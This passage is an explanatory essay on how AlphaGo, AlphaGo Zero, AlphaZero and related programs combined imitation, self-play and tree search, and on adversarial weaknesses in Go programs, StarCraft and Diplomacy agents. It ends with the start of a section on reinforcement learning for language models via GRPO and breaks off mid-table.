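In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more territory, and a player captures stones by filling every free point next to them. The rules don't score individual moves, so the players learn who won only at the end. A program can't search every continuation, because a typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which makes roughly $10^{360}$ possible games, compared with about $10^{123}$ for chess. It therefore has to pick out the few moves worth considering and judge who is ahead without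 playing to the end.

### The 2016 program

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a *policy network* to imitate human players by predicting their moves. They used about 30 million positions from 160,000 games on an online server, all by players ranked between 6 and 9 dan. The network predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time on positions it hadn't seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. When it played without looking ahead, its rating was 1,517 on the Elo scale, which chess also uses. Fan Hui, the European champion, had a rating of 2,908.

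Next came reinforcement learning. The researchers copied the policy network and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, they adjusted its parameters $\rho$ for every move $a_t$ that it had played in a position $s_t$:

$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

Here $z_t$ is +1 if the network won the game and −1 if it lost, so a win makes all of its moves in that game more likely and a loss makes them all less likely. The signal is crude, because a blunder in a won game gets the same reward as the move that won it. Over many games, though, good moves turn up in wins more often than bad moves do. After a day of training and 1.28 million games, the new network won more than 80% of its games against the imitator.

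An 80% score corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, or roughly one amateur rank. This stage is the part of AlphaGo most like the reward loop for language models. It took the network past its imitation of human players, and perhaps past the players it had imitated, but left it more than 1,000 points below Fan Hui.

The researchers also needed a *value network*, which looks at a position and predicts who will win. They first trained it on the human games, but it memorised the results, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on games it hadn't seen. The researchers then generated 30 million new games and kept only one position from each. In each game, the imitating network played the opening, a single random move followed, and the reinforcement-learning network finished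 the game against itself. The errors became 0.226 and 0.234, so the memorising had almost stopped. The human record held too few games for this task, whatever their quality, and self-play could supply as many as the researchers needed.

The last part was *Monte Carlo tree search*. Before each move, the program ran thousands of simulations, favouring moves that had done well in earlier simulations and moves that the policy network suggested but the search had hardly examined. When a simulation reached a new position, the program estimated who was winning. Half of this estimate came from the value network and half from a *rollout*, a quick game to the end in which a small, fast policy picked the moves for both sides. The program then used the estimate to update the average for every move that led to that position. When time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often in the simulations.

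Silver and colleagues rated versions of the program with different parts switched off:

| Parts in use | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network alone, without search | 1,517 |
| Search with policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Search with policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Search with all three | 2,890 |
| Search with all three, on many machines | 3,140 |

The version with a policy network and rollouts contains no reinforcement learning, since both of its policies learned from human moves. Search therefore added about 900 points to pure imitation. The value network, which came from reinforcement learning, added about 470 more. These shares depend on the order of addition. If the value network comes first, it adds 660 points and the rollouts then add 713. Search over human-trained parts still left the program about 500 points below Fan Hui, and only the complete program reached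 his level on one machine.

The finished AlphaGo took its candidate moves from the network that imitated people, not from the reinforcement-learning policy. The imitation network worked better inside the search, even though it lost four games in five in direct play against the reinforcement-learning policy. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

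For example, suppose the imitation network gives a position's best move a probability of 5%, while the reinforcement-learning network gives it 0.1% because it puts 98% on another move that usually wins. Without search, the second network may well play better on average. But the search explores moves in proportion to these probabilities, at least at first, so with the second network it may never examine the best move. A narrower policy can therefore make fewer mistakes on its own but be less useful for choosing which moves to search.

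For judging positions, however, a value network trained on games played by the reinforcement-learning policy worked better than one trained on games played by the policy that imitated human players. The first AlphaGo therefore relied on human games to learn which moves to consider and on self-play to learn how to evaluate the resulting positions.

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, although he won two of five faster, informal games. In March 2016 a stronger version, now known as AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. The match is best remembered for the unexpected Move 37. AlphaGo Lee had larger networks, and its value network learned from games played by the full program, including its search. DeepMind repeated this step several times, using each improved program to generate games for the next value network. The policy network didn't yet learn from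 the search in this way.

### Training a network to predict its own search

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues extended the loop to the policy and removed the human games. AlphaGo Zero uses a single network that outputs a probability for every move and a value for the position. The network starts with random parameters, so its first games are nearly random play. The program has the rules, which it needs to simulate moves and score finished games, and the researchers also used the board's grid and symmetries. It uses no rollouts and no other knowledge of Go.

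At each step of a simulation, the search picks the move $a$ with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions the search reached through this move, and ranges from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The other term is a bonus for exploring, scaled by the constant $c$. It is proportional to the move's *prior* $P(s,a)$, the probability the network gave the move before the search, and shrinks as $N(s,a)$, the number of visits to the move, goes up. The search mostly follows the network's suggestions early on, and the average values count for more as the visits add up.

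Take a position with three legal moves. The network gives A a prior of 60%, B 30% and C 10%. Suppose that C is in fact the best of them, and that looking ahead gives average values of 0.10 for A, 0.00 for B and 0.28 for C, which correspond to winning 55%, 50% and 64% of the time. (The numbers are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, $c$ is 1 and each visit to a move returns the same value.)

Eight of the first ten simulations go to A and two go to B. This shrinks the bonuses for A and B so much that the search tries C at about the eleventh simulation. C has a higher value than the others, so it gets most of the later visits. After 100 simulations, A has 30 visits, B has 10 and C has 60.

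These counts are a better policy than the one the network started with. Choosing moves by the network's original probabilities would win about 54% of the time, and choosing them in proportion to the visits would win about 60%. The training step then adjusts the network so that its own probabilities move towards 30/10/60. If it learns them perfectly, the next search of the same position starts from there, and so on:

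| | A | B | C | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network before any search | 60% | 30% | 10% | 54% |
| After the first search | 30% | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| After the second search | 12% | 2% | 86% | 63% |
| After the third search | 4% | 0% | 96% | 64% |

By the third round, the network alone picks better moves than the network and search together did in the first. This is a *policy improvement* step, the reinforcement learning term for a procedure that takes one policy and returns a better one.

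There is a mathematical account of why the visit counts improve the policy. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, proved that the share of visits each move receives closely follows the probabilities $y$ that maximise

$$\sum_a y_a\,Q(s,a) - \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, y), \qquad \lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{m+N}$$

for $N$ simulations and $m$ legal moves. The sum is the average value of playing by $y$, and the KL term is a penalty for departing from the network's prior. The weight of the penalty, $\lambda_N$, falls as the search gets longer. In the example, it is 0.097 after 100 simulations. After 1,600, the number that AlphaGo Zero used in training, it would be 0.025, and C would receive about 89% of the visits in the very first search. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) adds a handy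 way to recognise the optimum, which is that every move then has the same score under the selection rule. After 100 simulations in the example, the three scores are 0.29, 0.27 and 0.30, so the search is already close.

Repeating this changes the values as well as the probabilities, because the same process is going on in all the positions that come after C. If the values stayed fixed, repetition would only increase the probability of C, a move the network already suggested one time in ten. Suppose the opponent has a strong reply to C, but the network gives it a prior of only 1%, so early searches rarely look at it. Once the network has learned from other games to give such replies a higher prior, the search examines this one sooner. C's average value might then fall from 0.28 to −0.10, and the visits would go back to A. The improvement compounds because each search starts from better suggestions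 than the last and can use its 1,600 simulations to explore moves that earlier searches didn't have enough simulations to examine. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt the program, described this on the Dwarkesh Podcast as moving the first 1,000 steps of search into the network and then adding another 1,000 on top.

The network trains on positions from its recent games by minimising a loss with three terms:

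$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the value output $v$ with the actual result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. If the network gave a position a value of 0.1 and the player won, this term is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The second compares the network's move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ with the search's visit shares $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. With the numbers above it starts at 1.66 and reaches its minimum, 0.90, when the network outputs 30/10/60. The last term keeps the parameters $\theta$ small, to discourage memorising. (Its $c$ is a different constant from the one in the selection rule.)

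The second term is a cross-entropy loss, the same kind that a language model minimises in pretraining. AlphaGo Zero is therefore still an imitator in a sense, but it imitates a player slightly better than itself. That player improves as AlphaGo Zero does, whereas a model that imitates human games has a fixed target.

AlphaGo Zero's search also gives each position its own training target, whoever wins the game. In the 2016 program's reinforcement learning, a loss made all 100 or so of a player's moves less likely, so it took a great many games to separate the good moves from the bad. Reinforcement learning for language models usually has no comparable target for each step.

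The search does not always improve the policy. If it had stopped after ten simulations in the example, the counts would have been 8, 2 and 0, and training on them would have pushed the best move towards a probability of zero. Grill and colleagues note that AlphaZero, a later program with the same kind of search, plays much worse with few simulations, partly because a move's target can improve only if the search visits the move at least once. AlphaGo Zero reduces this risk by giving random noise a 25% weight in the priors at the start of each search, so that any legal move may be tried. During the first 30 moves of a training game, it also picks each move with probability proportional to its visits, which keeps the positions varied.

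Bad value estimates are the other danger. If the network wrongly judges the positions after C to be lost, more search makes the policy worse. Jang points out that this is a serious problem at the beginning, when the values are random. The network can start learning because finished games have real results. Positions near the end are easy to judge, so the network learns those first, and the search then carries the information back to earlier positions. Programs that always resign early can lose the ability to judge these late positions. AlphaGo Zero's developers had it play one game in ten to the end regardless, mainly to measure how often it resigned games it could have won. Without the results of finished games, nothing would tie the values to the rules of Go, and the network would be training on its own guesses.

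### Human-trained and self-taught players

The first run of AlphaGo Zero lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games, with about 0.4 seconds of search per move. After 36 hours, the program overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it played 100 games against AlphaGo Lee and won them all, using 4 of Google's AI chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

That famous score is poor evidence about the effect of human data, because nearly everything else had changed as well. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of the network's design separately, by training four designs on the same set of self-play games. Switching to a residual network, a more modern type, added over 600 rating points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. The whole gap between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points. Gains measured in different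 conditions don't simply add up, but a better design might explain most of the gap.

In a more controlled comparison in the same paper, the researchers trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves in the human games from the online server, and combined it with search. This player was much stronger at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

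The network trained on human games remained better at predicting human moves. It predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games, while AlphaGo Zero predicted 49.0% after three days of training. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero reached only 51.3% after 40 days, although by then it was far stronger than any human. Agreement with experts had stopped being a useful test of how well a player plays, because a move that differs from the professional's counts as an error even when it is better.

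The results for predicting who won the professional games are less clear. According to the paper's text, the human-trained network did better, but the paper's table shows the reverse, with an error of 0.207 for the human-trained network and 0.177 for AlphaGo Zero. The table's figures would help explain the match results, since the search depends on accurate values. They would also fit what happened in 2016, when a value network trained on human games memorised them. To prevent a repeat, the researchers gave the value term a weight of just 0.01 when they trained on human games.

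With the same network design, self-play produced a much better player than imitation did, but the comparison doesn't isolate a single reason. The self-taught network had better targets for its moves, many more games, and a value output that could train at full weight. The human games also came from amateurs. A network trained on an equally large collection of professional games would presumably have done better, but no such collection exists.

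The second run lasted 40 days, with a network twice as deep and 29 million games. Its main opponent was AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero won their match by 89 games to 11. The ratings, from a tournament with five seconds per move, were as follows:

| Player | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | None | 5,185 |
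| AlphaGo Master | At the start | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | At the start | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (which beat Fan Hui) | At the start | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | None | 3,055 |

Although Master ranked second, it is especially relevant to the dispute over generative models because, like a language model, it started by learning from human data. It used the same algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but trained on human games first. It ended up more than 1,000 points above AlphaGo Lee and well beyond any human. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of that program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attributed its strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". But Master's results suggest that starting from human games is not much of a constraint if self-play and search follow.

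Master finished 327 Elo points behind AlphaGo Zero, possibly in part because it started from human games. But it also kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-designed input features and rollouts, and any of these differences could have contributed to the gap. No match in the paper was between two programs that differed only in whether they started from human games.

Without search during play, AlphaGo Zero's rating falls by 2,130 points, as the bottom row of the table shows. The network alone is about as strong as Fan Hui was in 2015, and it would probably lose to the best human professionals, who have ratings of around 3,600 to 3,800. Superhuman play in this version therefore came from the network and search together. Search also contributed a great deal to the network's own rating of 3,055, because it produced every move target used in training. The 2016 policy network, which had only imitated people,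 reached 1,517 without search, though it was also smaller and had an older design.

These ratings make it hard to separate reinforcement learning's contribution from that of search. In the 2016 program, reinforcement learning without search improved the policy by about one amateur rank, and search without reinforcement learning added about 900 points. Much larger gains came when search supplied the moves to learn from and learning gave the search better priors and values. Human games were a useful start, but the program could find everything they provided by itself.

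### Other games, and Go without search

The method did not depend on anything specific to Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) applied almost the same algorithm, now called AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. AlphaZero dropped the tricks that relied on the symmetry of a Go board, and its value output accounted for draws as well as wins. It also generated training games with the latest network, whereas AlphaGo Zero had required a new network to win more than 55% of its games against the current best before using it for this.

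AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo, the leading shogi program, in under two. Training was this fast because 5,000 of Google's chips were generating games in parallel. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and beat Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40 at Go.

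Stockfish is a useful opponent for judging the role of human knowledge because it evaluated positions using features that people had designed and tuned over many years. It examined 70 million positions per second, while AlphaZero examined 80,000 and had learned which ones to look at without any human games. The training method carried over between games, but the skill did not. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, points out that each game needed its own network, and that one trained on chess can't play Go well.

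All of these programs search while they train, which leaves open whether self-play could have worked without it. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, tried this with a program called QZero. It starts from random play, sees no human games and never looks ahead through a tree. Its single network takes a position and gives each of the 362 possible moves (361 points on the board, plus passing) a number $Q$, an estimate of how well the game will turn out after that move. The policy follows directly from these numbers, with higher-valued moves more likely:

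$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)$$

The constant $\alpha$ acts as a temperature, and Liu and Wang set it to 0.081. To train the network, they store the moves from its games in a buffer of 150 million or more and draw random batches from it. For each stored move, which led from position $s$ to position $s'$, the training target is

$$y = r - \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\bigl[Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\bigr]$$

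The reward $r$ is zero until the game ends. The sum is the value of the new position to the opponent, who moves next, plus a bonus for keeping the policy varied. It has a minus sign because what is good for the opponent is bad for the player. If the network estimates that the opponent now stands at +2, the move that led there gets a target of −2. These targets gradually carry the results of finished games back to the opening, one move at a time. AlphaGo Zero's search compares many continuations before each move, whereas QZero has to get the same information from a very large number of games.

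Such methods have a reputation for failing on large problems because the network learns from its own estimates, which are worthless at first. QZero failed this way in three attempts, its outputs collapsing to the same number for every move. Liu and Wang then added an initial training phase that used final game results as targets, and all three attempts with it succeeded. AlphaGo Zero has a similar safeguard, since its value output always trains on real results.

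After five months of training on seven graphics cards, QZero settled at 5 dan on an online Go platform, which Liu and Wang put at about 2,000 to 2,100 Elo. They describe this as comparable to AlphaGo, meaning AlphaGo without its search, which they rate at about 2,200. The 2016 paper lists 1,517 for AlphaGo's policy network alone and 2,890 for the full program on one machine. If the platform's ratings are on a similar scale, QZero is stronger than AlphaGo's network trained on human games, but far weaker than the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui and about 1,000 points below AlphaGo Zero's network without search.

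Self-play without search or human data can therefore get from random moves to strong amateur play. Nobody has yet shown that it can reach superhuman Go. QZero used a tiny fraction of AlphaZero's hardware and was still improving at a nearly constant rate when Liu and Wang tested it. Its rating therefore doesn't show whether search is necessary for superhuman play or only a faster way to reach it.

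## What did self-play discover in Go, and how far does the result carry?

DeepMind's programs found moves and opening sequences that professional Go players hadn't known, and professionals soon copied some of them. Yet programs trained the same way can lose to opponents that amateurs can beat. Go also suits self-play unusually well. In StarCraft and Diplomacy, developers got better results by starting from human games.

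### Move 37

AlphaGo played its most famous move, move 37, on 10 March 2016 in its second game against Lee Sedol. It was a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to limit its territory. Shoulder hits are common, but this one was on the fifth line from the edge, where players thought it gave the opponent too much territory along the side. According to ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*, people first thought it was a mistake, Lee took 15 minutes to reply, and the move proved decisive in AlphaGo's win.

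Google reported after the match that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move. Fan Hui said on Google Arts & Culture that this estimate came from AlphaGo's own calculations, so it is almost certainly the move's probability under the policy network trained to imitate human players.

That probability is very low but not zero. With 36 stones already on the board, a player choosing at random would pick any given point about 0.3% of the time, and the network gave Move 37 about one-thirtieth of that probability. The estimate could easily be off, because the network in the published version of AlphaGo had learned from strong amateurs rather than professionals like Lee, and checking such a small probability would take tens of thousands of similar positions.

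The figure is also less extraordinary than it sounds, because every position has so many unlikely moves. Suppose that 200 of the 325 or so available points each have a probability of 1 in 10,000. People will then play one of those moves on 2% of their turns, or about three times in a game of 150 moves. Most of these moves will be blunders, but Google gave the same estimate for Lee's Move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win.

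Move 37 was unusual because AlphaGo identified it as a good move. Ten thousand samples from the imitation network would include it about once, but sampling would not distinguish it from the other moves to which the network gave equally low probabilities. The search could distinguish it by exploring the positions that followed. Under the selection rule described earlier, with $c$ set to 1, the exploration bonus for a move with such a low prior is 0.004 after 1,600 simulations but 0.1 after a million, so a long search is much more likely to try the move and find that it leads to good positions.

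*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that AlphaGo must have learned the value of the move in self-play, and that it might never have learned it if its training games hadn't happened to explore such moves. This is probably right but not certain, because in the published version of AlphaGo the rollouts, which imitated human play, also contributed to the evaluations. Running the search on the same position with the value network switched off would help settle the question.

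Move 37 supports the claim that search and learned evaluation can find a valuable move that imitation alone would almost never choose. *What was so great about Move 37* describes how some people use "Move 37" as shorthand for creative ideas that imitation could never produce. That goes too far, because the imitation network could have produced the move, though very rarely.

### Corner sequences and ladders

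AlphaGo Zero is better evidence of discovery because it started without human games. Go players have developed many *joseki*, standard corner sequences that give both sides a fair result. Silver and colleagues recorded when five of these first appeared in the program's training games, and which sequences it played most often at each stage.

After ten hours of training, the program preferred a weak corner move. After 47 hours, it most often played the three-three invasion, a move professionals also use, in which a player enters the opponent's corner at the point three lines from both edges. It later switched to a variation that Silver and colleagues describe as previously unknown. At three hours, the program focused on capturing stones, as a beginner would, but by 70 hours it was playing balanced games with several fights going on at once.

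The rediscoveries suggest that much traditional Go knowledge reflects the game itself and not just human habit, since AlphaGo Zero had never seen a human game. In chess, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many correspondences between human concepts and patterns that formed inside AlphaZero's network during training. The sequences that AlphaGo Zero dropped are more informative about the limits of human data, because a program that imitated experts well would have kept playing them. AlphaGo Zero was far stronger than any person and chose other sequences, which is good evidence that these were at least as good, though not that each was the best possible.

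AlphaGo Zero learned some parts of Go in a different order than people do. In a *ladder*, one player chases a group of stones in a zigzag that may cross the whole board, and a single distant stone can decide whether the group escapes. Beginners learn ladders early because the moves are forced and can be followed one at a time. AlphaGo Zero mastered them only much later in training.

Self-play may not be the main reason. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* that AlphaZero's type of network is built from layers that process small neighbourhoods of the board. When they trained such a network on a million human games, it recognised ladders with only 59% accuracy. A network in which some layers relate distant points directly reached 80% after training on the same games.

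### What people learned from the programs

By October 2017, professionals were copying some of AlphaGo's opening moves in tournaments, including an early three-three invasion. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) noted that this hadn't yet led to consistent wins, perhaps because players didn't know how to follow them up.

Evidence from the following years is stronger. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) covers more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a superhuman Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with their chance after the move the program would have chosen. By this measure, professional play had barely changed in quality for decades before it began to improve after 2016. Players also made more moves not seen in earlier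 games, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

The study can't fully separate understanding from copying. Professionals now train with programs much like the one used to grade them, so anyone who memorises a program's recommendations will score better. A move that is new in human play may also have been prepared at home with a program. Either way, people were using knowledge that hadn't been in the human record.

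In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used chess to test more directly whether people can learn such knowledge. They looked for concepts in AlphaZero, representing each as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find complex concepts, they took positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they calculated a direction that separated the line of play the search chose from lines it rejected.

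They then tested whether each candidate concept was teachable, meaning that a weaker version of AlphaZero could study examples of it and then choose the right moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second test removed about a quarter of the rest, because AlphaZero's games didn't account for those concepts consistently better than human games did.

Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then tried puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. Each stage had 12 or 16 puzzles, so together they solved 13 of 52 before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterward, with the fourth grandmaster improving by one puzzle.

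In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop. A grandmaster in the same position had simply developed the bishop. Provoking a weakness like this is an old idea, but the researchers were struck by a line several moves later in which White gives up the queen for long-term pressure. The sacrifice works only because the pawn has moved.

These results are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group. The grandmasters may have improved partly because they worked out that the answers favoured unusual moves, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. The novelty test shows only that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human games, so some player may still have had the idea before.

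### How weak players beat superhuman programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported a serious weakness in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained a second program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. When KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which makes it much stronger than any person, the second program won 97% of 1,000 games. With 10 million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

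The attacker loses to most amateurs, but it can lead KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The researcher even won after giving the bot the enormous advantage of nine extra stones.

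There was a good theoretical reason to expect self-play to prevent this. In a game with two players, where one side's gain is the other's loss, some strategy guarantees a certain result against every possible opponent. If $u(\pi,\sigma)$ is the average result for a player who uses strategy $\pi$ against an opponent who uses $\sigma$, then

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma} u(\pi,\sigma) = \min_{\sigma}\max_{\pi} u(\pi,\sigma)$$

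The left side is the best result the player can guarantee without knowing what the opponent will do. The right side is the lowest result the opponent can hold the player to. Because the two are equal, a player with an optimal strategy has no weakness to exploit. In Go, such a player would win at least half of its games on average against anyone, provided the players alternate colours. Idealised forms of self-play provably reach an optimal strategy, but KataGo's losses show that its actual training ended far from one.

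One likely reason is that self-play exposes only the mistakes that a program's copies can exploit. If neither copy detects that a ring of stones is in danger, neither attacks it, so the error never leads to a loss and training never corrects it. More self-play of the same kind can improve the rest of the program's play without fixing this error.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to close the gap. KataGo's developer had already started a small share of its training games from positions that contained vulnerable rings. Tseng and colleagues themselves ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. They also trained a new program by self-play with a *vision transformer*, a type of network that relates distant parts of the board directly. In each case, they then trained another attacker against the result. The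 table compares the outcomes with Wang and colleagues' test of the undefended program:

| Defence | Games won by the attacker | Defender's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 1,000,000 |
| Training from vulnerable positions | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The first two defences helped somewhat. After the nine rounds, the program beat all the earlier attackers nearly every time. A separately trained attacker won 81% of games when the defender used 512 simulations per move and 4% when it used 4,096. Known attacks were easy to fix, but small changes to the size of the ring or the stones inside it brought the weakness back, although people handle these variations just as easily. The networks seem to have learned particular shapes instead of the general rule that an amateur picks up quickly.

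The weakness persisted after a change of network, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely cause, because the program only faces an opponent that plays as it does. But attacks also worked on Ju and colleagues' standard network, which had learned from human games, not self-play. In a test based on 24 of Wang and colleagues' games, attacks succeeded 70% of the time against this network and 24% of the time against Ju and colleagues' mixed design. Human games may lack the crucial positions for the opposite reason, that both players see the danger and avoid it. If so, a network can be badly wrong about positions missing from its training games, wherever those games come from.

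AlphaGo's successors beat people in ordinary play, but they lack some of the understanding of Go that people have. Wang and colleagues suggest that training against a varied population of opponents might make programs more robust, and cite the StarCraft program AlphaStar as an example.

### What Go supplies

Four features of Go made AlphaGo Zero possible. The rules are exact, a program can simulate as many games as the hardware allows, the result of each game is certain and takes little computation to determine, and the two players have directly opposed interests, so a copy of the program makes a suitable opponent.

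The result depended on a very large supply of games. AlphaGo Zero finished about 19 games per second during its three-day run. In total, it played 67 times as many as the 73,000 a person would play at five games a day for 40 years. In MIT Technology Review's *AlphaGo Zero Shows Machines Can Become Superhuman Without Any Help* (2017), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos cited the number of games as a reason not to read too much into the result. He would have been more impressed by a program that beat Lee after playing about as many games as Lee had.

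Two other games show what happens when the conditions are less favourable:

| | Go | StarCraft II | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and result | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| Players | Two, opposed | Two, opposed | Seven, with shifting alliances |
| Hidden information | None | Most of the opponent's activity | The others' orders for the turn |
| Possible actions at each step | About 250 | About $10^{26}$ | More than $10^{20}$ |

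StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Its usual two-player form has all four of Go's features, but DeepMind started AlphaStar from human play. The program first learned to imitate nearly a million recorded games, which alone made it better than about 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning then took it above 99.8% of them by 2019. During this stage, it played against a league that included programs trained to find its weaknesses, and a penalty kept its play from becoming too different from human play.

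Even two players making random moves will finish a game of Go with a winner, so a program can learn from its first games. A random StarCraft player will almost never gather resources, put up the right buildings and assemble an army in a sensible order, so it gets very little useful feedback. DeepMind's StarCraft program learned these long sequences from human games, and versions trained without human games did much worse. OpenAI's program for Dota 2, another complex video game, used no human games and beat the world champions in 2019, but its developers gave it extra rewards for intermediate achievements such as earning gold.

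AlphaStar's result also fell short of AlphaGo's. It reached the top rank, Grandmaster, without clearly surpassing the best human players.

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe, and nobody gets far without help from others. An order to support a neighbour's attack is wasted unless the neighbour attacks, so a good move depends on what the others expect. The guarantee for two opposed players doesn't apply. Different groups of players can settle on different conventions that work well, much as drivers can all keep left or all keep right.

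In 2021, researchers at Facebook trained a program called DORA from scratch on a version of Diplomacy without conversation. It became superhuman in a two-player variant. In the full game, it learned a style that worked with copies of itself but not with agents whose training had started from human games. Those agents were stand-ins for people, so the result suggests that DORA would also have had trouble coordinating with real players. More self-play wouldn't necessarily have helped, because DORA couldn't learn from its own games which conventions people use.

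A later program from the same company, Diplodocus, went back to human data. Its training rewarded winning but penalised it for straying too far from a model that imitated people. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human players in 2022, two versions of Diplodocus scored higher on average than any other participant who played more than two games. Here, human data was useful beyond saving time at the start, because the program needed to know how people play to cooperate with them and beat them.

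## How does reinforcement learning change what a language model can produce?

Reinforcement learning for language models often combines a reward with a penalty for diverging from the starting model, as Diplodocus's training did. Each update makes some of the answers the model has just sampled more likely and others less likely. Researchers disagree about whether many such updates can lead to answers the base model would almost never have produced.

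### One update

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the details of one training run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model writes 16 answers at a temperature of 1. Each answer can earn a verifiable reward for correctness and another for keeping to the required format. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group to get the answer's *advantage*:

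$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose that 16 samples of the primes question contain 77 five times, 78 eight times, 75 twice and 58 once. Leaving out the format reward, the average is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each 77 has an advantage of +1.48 and each wrong answer −0.67. The update then moves the model's parameters $\theta$ by

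$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} A_i\, \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\partial \theta}$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y_i$ to question $x$. This is almost the rule that trained AlphaGo's policy network in 2016, with the advantage in place of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the update could adjust the model's raw score for each number separately, one large step (of size 1) would raise 77 from 30% to 47% and cut 78 from 50% to 35%. Real steps are much smaller, and GRPO also limits how much it can gain by changing an answer's probability in a single batch.

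Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If only one of the 16 answers is correct, its advantage is 3.87. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are correct, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A question that the model gets right 1% of the time will produce no correct answer in 85% of groups. Some developers therefore drop questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, a practice that *Physics-R1* (2026) describes.

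Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, prove that several popular algorithms do nearly the same thing. Each one raises some increasing function of $p$, the probability that the model answers a question correctly. The algorithms differ in how much a small rise in $p$ counts on hard and easy questions:

| Algorithm | Function it raises | Weight when $p$ is 50% | Weight when $p$ is 1% |
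|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, the basic method from 1992 | $p$ | 1 | 1 |
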